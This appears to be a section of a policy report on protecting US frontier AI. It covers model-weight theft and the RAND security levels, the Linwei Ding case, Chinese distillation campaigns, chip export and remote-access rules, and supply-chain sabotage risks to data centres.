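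Secrecy about the rules can distort competition among American companies. A developer that wasn't at the August meetings doesn't know whether its next model will be covered, or how companies become trusted partners with early access to a rival's model. The critics cited by Nolan warn that Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Because a company can't challenge a rule it hasn't read, people who distrust regulation have at least as much reason to object as people who want more of it.

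It is also harder to learn from the results. CAISI used to publish reports on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. The halt must have been recent, because NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans shouldn't have to accept AI's most consequential outputs based on trust in institutions, without verifiable evidence.

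A tester can publish a model's scores while keeping the test questions secret, as UK AISI did with Mythos. A hospital's IT staff could learn from the report that the model was able to attack small, poorly defended networks, and that they should start with security updates, access controls and good logs. The report contained no instructions a criminal could use to carry out the attack.

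## How could model weights be stolen, and what can government add?

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, however much testers have helped the developer improve them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the most detailed public study of how to prevent such a theft, defines five levels of security. RAND concludes that no company could yet reach the highest level and expects that doing so would require help from the national-security agencies. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at the third level or just below it.

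### What the thief gets

OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Newer models cost far more to train. RAND estimates that running a stolen model of GPT-4's generation would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The weights take up a few terabytes at most and fit on a portable drive.

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's supervision but still needs chips to run the model, though a few dozen might be enough for a small team of hackers. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND doesn't think this is much of an obstacle, because an engineer can memorize the plan and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

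The ability to build the next model is harder to steal than the weights, which don't include the data, the methods or the lessons of failed experiments. A stolen model would therefore become outdated. Chinese models were about six or seven months behind American ones in late 2026, so a Chinese company that stole the best American model on its release day, and learned nothing from it, would have expected to build an equally good one within about seven months anyway. The theft would be worth more if the stolen model helped build its successor, for example by writing research code.

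Unreleased models are especially valuable to a thief because nobody outside the company can imitate them by studying their answers, and banks and hospitals have had no time to prepare for them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues for protecting these models.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff from frontier AI companies, and identified 38 methods of attack in nine families. In several families, the attacker works through software by exploiting a flaw, stealing a password, or finding a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights. Other attackers work through people and suppliers. They bribe or blackmail an employee, get an accomplice hired, or tamper with equipment before the company buys it. Some methods require the attacker to get close to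 the machines, either to pick up their electronic emissions or to walk in. One family is specific to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers. RAND found real cases of the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against targets other than AI companies.

The variety of methods makes defense harder, because an attacker needs only one to work. Suppose each of the nine families gives a foreign spy service an independent 5% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 37%. If the company halves the risk from one family, the total falls only to 35%.

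The experts also scored how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but not for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered those eight.

These scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. Better evidence is hard to get. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public.

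### Five levels of security

Each level builds on the measures in the levels below it and matches one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy |
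| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on model weights being far larger than the text a model produces. Copying out a two-terabyte model through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second would take about 231 days, but the same connection could carry more than 20,000 tokens of ordinary answers every second. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm normal work.

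RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-three chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be 11% at SL3, about 1% at SL4 and less than 0.02% at SL5. This hypothetical calculation understates the risk, because real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch off several at once. Some of the experts therefore wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen. Others thought that unnecessary or impossible.

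Experts disagreed more about the top of the scale. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop any attacker to thinking nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the other levels, saying only that one could "plausibly" claim it would stop most such operations. *Superintelligence Strategy* roughly agrees with the pessimists.

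Since 2024, other researchers have tried to turn the top security level, SL5, into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of detailed requirements, argues that AI needs its own data centre standards because researchers must be able to work productively in them. RAND's SL5 measures could take years to implement, so a company that wants them for its 2029 models may have to start before it knows whether those models will justify the effort.

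### Where the companies stand

Anthropic gave one of the more specific public accounts of its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The controls were meant mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers without state backing, which is close to RAND's description of SL3. Anthropic did not claim they would stop the most capable states.

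Outside judgements had been much harsher. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claimed that the companies could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who use other people's hacking tools. That would put them at about SL1. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2.

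The most alarming assessment came in April 2025 from Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises the government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined data centres, hardware suppliers, staff and computer networks. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report concluded that neither the data centres nor the developers were ready to stop a capable state from stealing weights. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) drew on the report to call the leading laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and noted that Harris and Harris had extraordinary inside access. But Gladstone blacked out parts of the public version, so outsiders can't check some of its most important claims.

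The newest assessment, reported by the Financial Times in early December 2026, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a summary of that report, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Anonymous sources are weak evidence by themselves, and RAND never intended its levels as a formal grading system. However, the ratings fit what Anthropic had said about its own defences. Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that government and industry had to work together to protect the most powerful models. OpenAI said only that security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

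If the harsh judgement of 2024 and the ratings of 2026 are both right, the companies have improved a great deal in about two years. Attackers have improved too. RAND based its levels on what each class of attacker could do in 2024, when a large stock of software flaws unknown to developers distinguished leading states from other attackers. Claude Mythos and its rivals can find such flaws, so a criminal gang with access to a similar model may be able to do things that RAND expected only from an intelligence service. A company could therefore fall below SL3 without weakening any of its defences.

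### The engineer who copied Google's files

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer is the Linwei Ding case. Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. As far as the charges show, they did not include any model weights.

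Ding was also looking for work in China. A start-up there offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that describes Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be at the office.

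In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Ding had finished copying by the spring of 2023 and applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government only later that year. Chhabria found that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which was too late to support the charge (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

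Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding has appealed his remaining convictions, and the Justice Department has appealed the acquittal.

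Ding's lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). But on 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three linked firms, and accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from the theft of American trade secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's progress in AI has "nothing to do" with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

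### Has China stolen any weights?

Public claims about Chinese theft range from facts established in court to analysts' suspicions, and people often cite Ding's conviction to support all of them.

It is proven that an employee of a leading AI developer copied its secrets for most of a year while building ties with Chinese companies. Model weights have also leaked. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online soon after the company had shared them with researchers, and in early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Neither leak involved spies. As far as anyone knows, spies were also not involved in early 2023, when a hacker broke into OpenAI and read employees' internal discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI.

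Besides accusing Zhisuan, the American government has alleged that Chinese AI companies are distilling American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued this warning jointly in September. An official allegation deserves some weight, since agencies may have secret evidence, but the Justice Department also alleged that Ding had acted for China's benefit, and a judge found that it had not proved this.

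None of these cases or allegations is about China holding a copy of a closed American frontier model, and the claim that it already has one is conjecture. The lack of public evidence proves little, because a competent intelligence service would hide such a theft. The behaviour of Chinese companies is slightly better evidence against it. They publish the weights of many of their best models, which an American developer could compare with its own, and their models have stayed months behind American ones. Large-scale commercial use of stolen weights therefore looks unlikely, but this evidence would not reveal a copy that a spy agency kept for hacking.

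The claim that China *could* steal the weights has better support. Companies at SL3 are by definition vulnerable to attacks by leading states, and Anthropic accepts that it needs to do more to defend against them. But any estimate of China's chance of success in a given year is still a guess.

### What agencies could add

The cheapest help government can give is to warn companies which employees, suppliers or systems a foreign service is targeting. Agencies already do some of this. The NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023 that publishes advice and works with companies, and the September warning was a public example of what agencies can share. The FBI also routinely notifies victims of foreign hacking. Specific warnings are usually classified, so outsiders can't tell how many the AI companies receive, and a company can use one only if someone there has a clearance to read it.

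Agencies could also attack the companies' networks, with permission, and report what worked. RAND's SL4 calls for attack teams with intelligence-agency experience, and the NSA employs people who break into foreign networks. A few private firms hire former NSA staff, but those people may no longer know the latest methods. The June 2026 order provides for tests of how well a model can attack computers, but not of how well its developer could withstand an attack. The NSA may already run simulated break-ins at OpenAI or Anthropic, but neither the agency nor the companies have said so.

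Vetting would probably have done little in the Ding case, although it is the measure people most often associate with it. Google hired him in 2019, and prosecutors dated his first theft to 2022, so a background check at hiring would have had nothing to find. A system that detected an engineer uploading hundreds of confidential files would have been more useful, and a company can build one without the government. Some employees of AI companies have clearances for classified work, but no general system exists for vetting the researchers who build frontier models.

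Even the government's own security vetting fails to catch some insiders who steal. Peter Williams, an Australian executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets, although staff in that business normally need a security clearance. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that the Treasury sanctioned people and companies, some of them in Russia, for acquiring and distributing cyber tools harmful to American security.

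Counter-intelligence officers can check a job applicant's past. They also know how foreign services approach scientists, and can warn a company that an investor or a conference invitation is a front. The Action Plan of July 2025 asks the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with developers to guard against hackers and insiders, but little about the results is public. Congress went further in December 2025, when it told the Pentagon to write security requirements, covering theft and insider threats, for companies that supply it with AI. These would bind only developers that want the contracts.

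The most ambitious proposals would move the models to hardened or classified sites. For SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Isolating a model this way is technically possible for a limited purpose. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies. But those agencies were running a finished model for a few users. A developer would have to train new models on such a network, let hundreds of researchers experiment with them, and serve the public from somewhere else.

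The Institute for Progress proposes Special ComputeZones, where the government would speed up permits and power for very large data centres if the companies met strict security standards. President Biden ordered something similar in January 2025, offering federal land for AI data centres on conditions that included security. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that concentrates on faster permits. The Energy Department has since selected four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, but a fence around a site doesn't protect the weights from a hacker or an employee. The full version of Special Compute Zones remains a proposal.

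As of December 2026, the government can warn and advise developers, and is starting to use its contracts to demand better security. Regular simulated attacks, general vetting and classified sites for commercial models are either only proposals or secret.

### Foreign researchers and slower work

Many of the researchers on whom the American lead depends were born abroad, so a vetting system that excluded foreigners or frightened them away could do more harm than good. If some of those scientists went to work in China, it would benefit from both their work and the American loss. Screening by nationality could also miss threats, because a spy service can recruit citizens as well as foreigners. Officials may be tempted to screen this way after the Ding case, but Williams was from a close ally.

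If a company followed the advice to give only a few dozen people direct access to the weights, the government could vet those people closely without vetting thousands of others. The rest could still use the model through software that doesn't let them copy it. Limiting access works much less well for protecting research ideas, because a large staff has to know them.

Strict security also slows work. RAND says SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity than lower levels. At SL5, an engineer can't plug in an outside device, even to fix an urgent fault while customers wait.

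Whether strict security is worth the delay it causes depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose it cuts the chance that China steals the best model from 50% to 20%, and that a theft would erase a seven-month lead. Strict security would then save an average of 2.1 months of lead. A company that needed three extra months to build its next model because of the security measures would lose more of the lead than it protected. Someone who worries mainly about hackers or terrorists using the stolen model might still accept the delay.

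Warnings and simulated attacks would delay research less, because they take up some of the security team's time but don't change how researchers work. A sensible programme would start with those and keep the isolated networks for models dangerous enough to justify them. But some SL5 measures take years to prepare, so a company can't wait until it has such a model to begin.

### Can the government keep its own secrets?

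In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which kept the federal government's staff records, disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check files of about 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The files included details of people's debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which investigators had collected to decide who could be trusted. A foreign intelligence service could use similar files on AI researchers to work out whom to approach and how.

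The NSA's own loss is an even closer parallel to the theft of weights. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had used for years before telling Microsoft. Within months other attackers had built it into WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries by RAND's account, and NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Like model weights, the tools could be used by anyone who copied them, and the NSA couldn't get them back. The case also suggests that an agency may keep quiet about a flaw in a company's defences if it wants to use it against someone else.

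RAND counts intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. A start-up wouldn't necessarily do better, since agencies are among the most attractive targets in the world and the attacks they stop aren't published. But their record is a good reason not to give them copies of the weights. Every extra copy is another that could be stolen, and an agency doesn't need one to warn a developer or to test its defences by trying to break into its network. Pre-release testers should also use the model on the developer's servers where possible, rather than receive a copy.

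Companies also have reason to worry about what the government would want in return. An official who decides which employees may work on a model, or whether a data centre may keep operating on federal land, can use that power in a dispute about something else. If a company only receives warnings from the government, it can ignore them, and quarrelling with the White House would lose it nothing but future warnings. A company that has moved its models to a federal site is in a much weaker position, because leaving would mean rebuilding its data centre elsewhere. The measures most likely to stop a determined foreign state therefore also give Washington the most control over the companies.

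## What besides the weights needs protecting?

Making a model's weights impossible to copy would leave other risks in place. Chinese companies train their own models, largely with American chips, on the answers that American developers sell to millions of customers. A hostile state could tamper with foreign parts in the data centres that hold the weights. Many American businesses have also built products on Chinese models.

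### Learning from the answers

A company that wants its model to write better software needs many examples of good software. It can pay engineers to write them, or distil a stronger model by asking that model for examples and saving the answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes other uses of the stronger model, such as cleaning training data and grading the weaker model's attempts at a problem.

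Most distillation is legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Chinese companies therefore go through resellers, which run large networks of accounts under false identities and open a new account when a developer bans an old one.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

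| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless-sounding answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers. When it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. 80,000 Hours reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba later ran a much larger campaign, exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

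These numbers are easy to exaggerate when applied to a particular company. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and points out that even a third of that would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it received between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set of examples. The comparison works much better for MiniMax.

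### Washington's accusation

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo on 23 April 2026 accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tricked models into revealing proprietary information. The administration promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold the culprits accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would frighten China's laboratories. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai interprets the memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI and competition over it aligned with American interests.

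The threats became more specific after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected.

In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

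The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but part of their chronology conflicts with the models' release dates. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the list as it stands can't explain why the originals were so cheap.

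They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which fits the dates better. Fable 5 came out only weeks before K3, so its answers could have shaped only the later stages of K3's training.

### How much does distillation explain?

The best technical case against the agencies' view is *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an engineer at Zyphra, an American AI company that also distils other developers' models. The paper argues that distilled answers mainly give a model a start on reasoning problems, and that most of the improvement then comes from *reinforcement learning*. In this method, the model attempts problems that a computer can check, such as sums or programs, and learns from its successes. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason this way without any distilled examples, though less efficiently.

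That argument is strongest for problems with checkable answers. A computer can confirm that a sum is right, but only a capable judge can decide whether a long report is good or a large program has been rewritten well. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as such a judge. Cutting off access would therefore also affect the reinforcement learning that the Zyphra engineer expects to continue unharmed.

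Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much distillation helps. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the largest scored 62 percent on a set of hard science questions and the smallest scored 34 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1 itself. Another model, Olmo 3, beat rivals of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used methods other than distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a company's compute go several times further, though probably not ten times.

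The Institute for Progress has a similar estimate, which according to 80,000 Hours amounts to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Neither figure comes from a direct experiment on a Chinese frontier model. Such an experiment would require training the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Distillation therefore probably saves Chinese companies several months, but it is unlikely to be central to all their work. Chan told Congress that it doesn't fully explain their progress, and Fedasiuk, who wants sanctions for the fraud, expects that stopping it would "slow, not stop" them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed".

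### Catching the copyists

Anthropic could refuse a request to build a weapon because the request itself is suspicious. But a distiller may send thousands of ordinary requests, such as to analyse some data, so the developer has to look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some signs, such as use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits at once. The agencies also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since each sees only part of a campaign. Comparing records conflicts with some privacy promises. Amazon, for example, tells its cloud customers that it won't share their questions or the models' answers with the models' developers.

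The agencies further recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Developers can also send these customers to a weaker model without telling them. But they may do either to honest customers by mistake. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 business accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 1 percent of the honest accounts. About 100 of the 109 flagged accounts would then be honest, and a hospital or a law firm might be getting worse answers without knowing it. Developers can reduce these mistakes by checking a customer's identity before altering answers or switching models, but those checks cost money and put off some customers.

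A ban on distillation would do much more harm. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as a core technique for spreading AI through universities and businesses, and warns that the phrase "distillation attack" will give all of it a bad name. LawAI argues that "theft" is also an inaccurate term. Google found that researchers and companies around the world had tried to extract its models' abilities. Rules against fraudulent accounts would cover the objectionable conduct, whoever was responsible, without restricting ordinary research.

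### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

A company with distilled data still needs chips to train a model. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies get American chips in three ways.

Chinese companies can buy some advanced American chips legally. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips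 had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off buying in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just under the American limits.

Smugglers also supply chips to China. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can reduce the flow. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

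The biggest channel is renting chips abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there, so the chips never had to enter China, and they planned to train a model on them and fly home with it.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how hard such business is to police. It was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and Commerce agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling. According to the *New York Times*, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. In October 2026 the newspaper reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive,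 was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, but returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. The allegations about Megaspeed remain unproven in public.

### The November rule

The Commerce Department released a rule on rented chips on 16 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If the Malaysian servers held the usual eight chips each, the four engineers had rented more than three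 times that many chips.

A company that stays below the limit could still do useful work. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computation required. The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company could rent small amounts of computing power in many unconnected places. That would be enough for experiments or for answering customers' questions, but not for one very large training run.

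The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres must find out who owns their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's existing chips can come under the rule if the operator begins renting them to Chinese companies. But the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that anyone using the exemption must tell the Commerce Department. The same chips can train a language model, so officials will have to check how customers use them.

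The legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing remote access to computing capacity didn't count as an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had backed a bill to give it the power to regulate such access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The department now maintains that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Lawyers expected the rule to take effect on 19 November, its scheduled publication date in the Federal Register, and the department is taking comments for 60 days after publication.

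### Where is the chip?

Congress is considering location checks on exported chips, and Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can't be more than about 750 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip look further away, but can't make it look closer.

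These checks would help find chips moved from Malaysia to China, but they wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting chips that had never left Malaysia. Catching that requires knowing who the customer is, and a shell company can hide its owners more easily than a chip can fake its location. A chip that reports its location may also be harder to sell abroad, because foreign buyers may wonder whether it reports other information too.

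The annual defence bill may settle some of this. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December lawmakers had circulated revised language from several chip bills to include in it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act is the main proposal for location checks. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, but the provisions were still proposals at that point.

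### Do export controls slow China down?

Supporters of chip export controls argue that Chinese developers have the talent to build frontier models and lack only the chips. Anthropic makes this argument, though it competes with the companies the controls hold back. Some of the best evidence comes from China, where Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap with the United States may be widening. Chinese companies have also carried hard drives to Malaysia to use chips there, which they would have little reason to do if they had enough at home.

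Critics reply that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which then has more money to improve its chips and more engineers writing software for them. Huang wants to sell to China so that its developers keep using American technology. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but the mechanism is real, and Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market has grown quickly.

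It is harder to say how much of that growth the controls caused. China set up its main chip fund in 2014, long before Washington restricted AI chips, and Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200 when they were allowed to. So Beijing evidently wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does. But it might have been less determined, and Chinese companies less willing to put up with worse chips, if the American supply had been secure.

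Critics of chip controls also have less reason to oppose controls on the machines that make chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced of these machines, and the Dutch and American governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, Washington has also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, and in 2026 only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips used Chinese-made memory. These controls directly slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. Someone could support selling China finished chips and, without contradiction, oppose selling it the means of making them.

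Restrictions on chip sales to China lose sellers little revenue while chips are scarce. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027, so other customers will buy most of the chips that China can't. The losses will grow if supply catches up with demand.

Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer run. That seems a fair reading of the dispute. The controls probably slow Chinese training now and help Chinese chipmakers later. They are more worthwhile if the next few years are unusually important, for instance because AI is about to speed up its own development, than if the contest lasts for decades. But it is difficult to defend restricting Chinese access to chips while also approving large purchases. In the first months of 2026, the Commerce Department approved roughly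 a thousand times as many chips for Chinese buyers as a foreign data centre may now rent to them without a licence.

### Foreign parts in American data centres

Sabotage could reduce the United States' lead, even though it wouldn't give China any American technology. Besides AI chips, a data centre depends on transformers, batteries, cooling systems and the small computers that control them. A supplier could build in a hidden way to switch off one of these parts, or an intelligence service could tamper with it during delivery. Data centres now use so much electricity that sabotage could also affect other people on the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power at the same moment after a fault on a power line, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. Someone who controlled the switching equipment could cause a similar drop deliberately.

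Gladstone AI's 2025 report described one attack, with the details blacked out, that would cost about $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. It also warned that China could delay the replacement parts. That would require no hidden device, because a country that makes the parts can stop selling them.

There is little public evidence of sabotaged hardware. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese equipment for solar power and batteries. This is better evidence that sabotage is possible than that anyone planned it, since a manufacturer may install a radio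 for maintenance and leave it out of the documentation.

The evidence for software is much stronger. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating why logins took half a second longer than usual found a back door in XZ Utils, a free program that many servers use. The person who planted it had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the program. AI developers rely on a great deal of free software like this. In December 2022 an attacker slipped a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, one of the main tools for building AI models, and the package copied passwords and keys from the machines that installed it.

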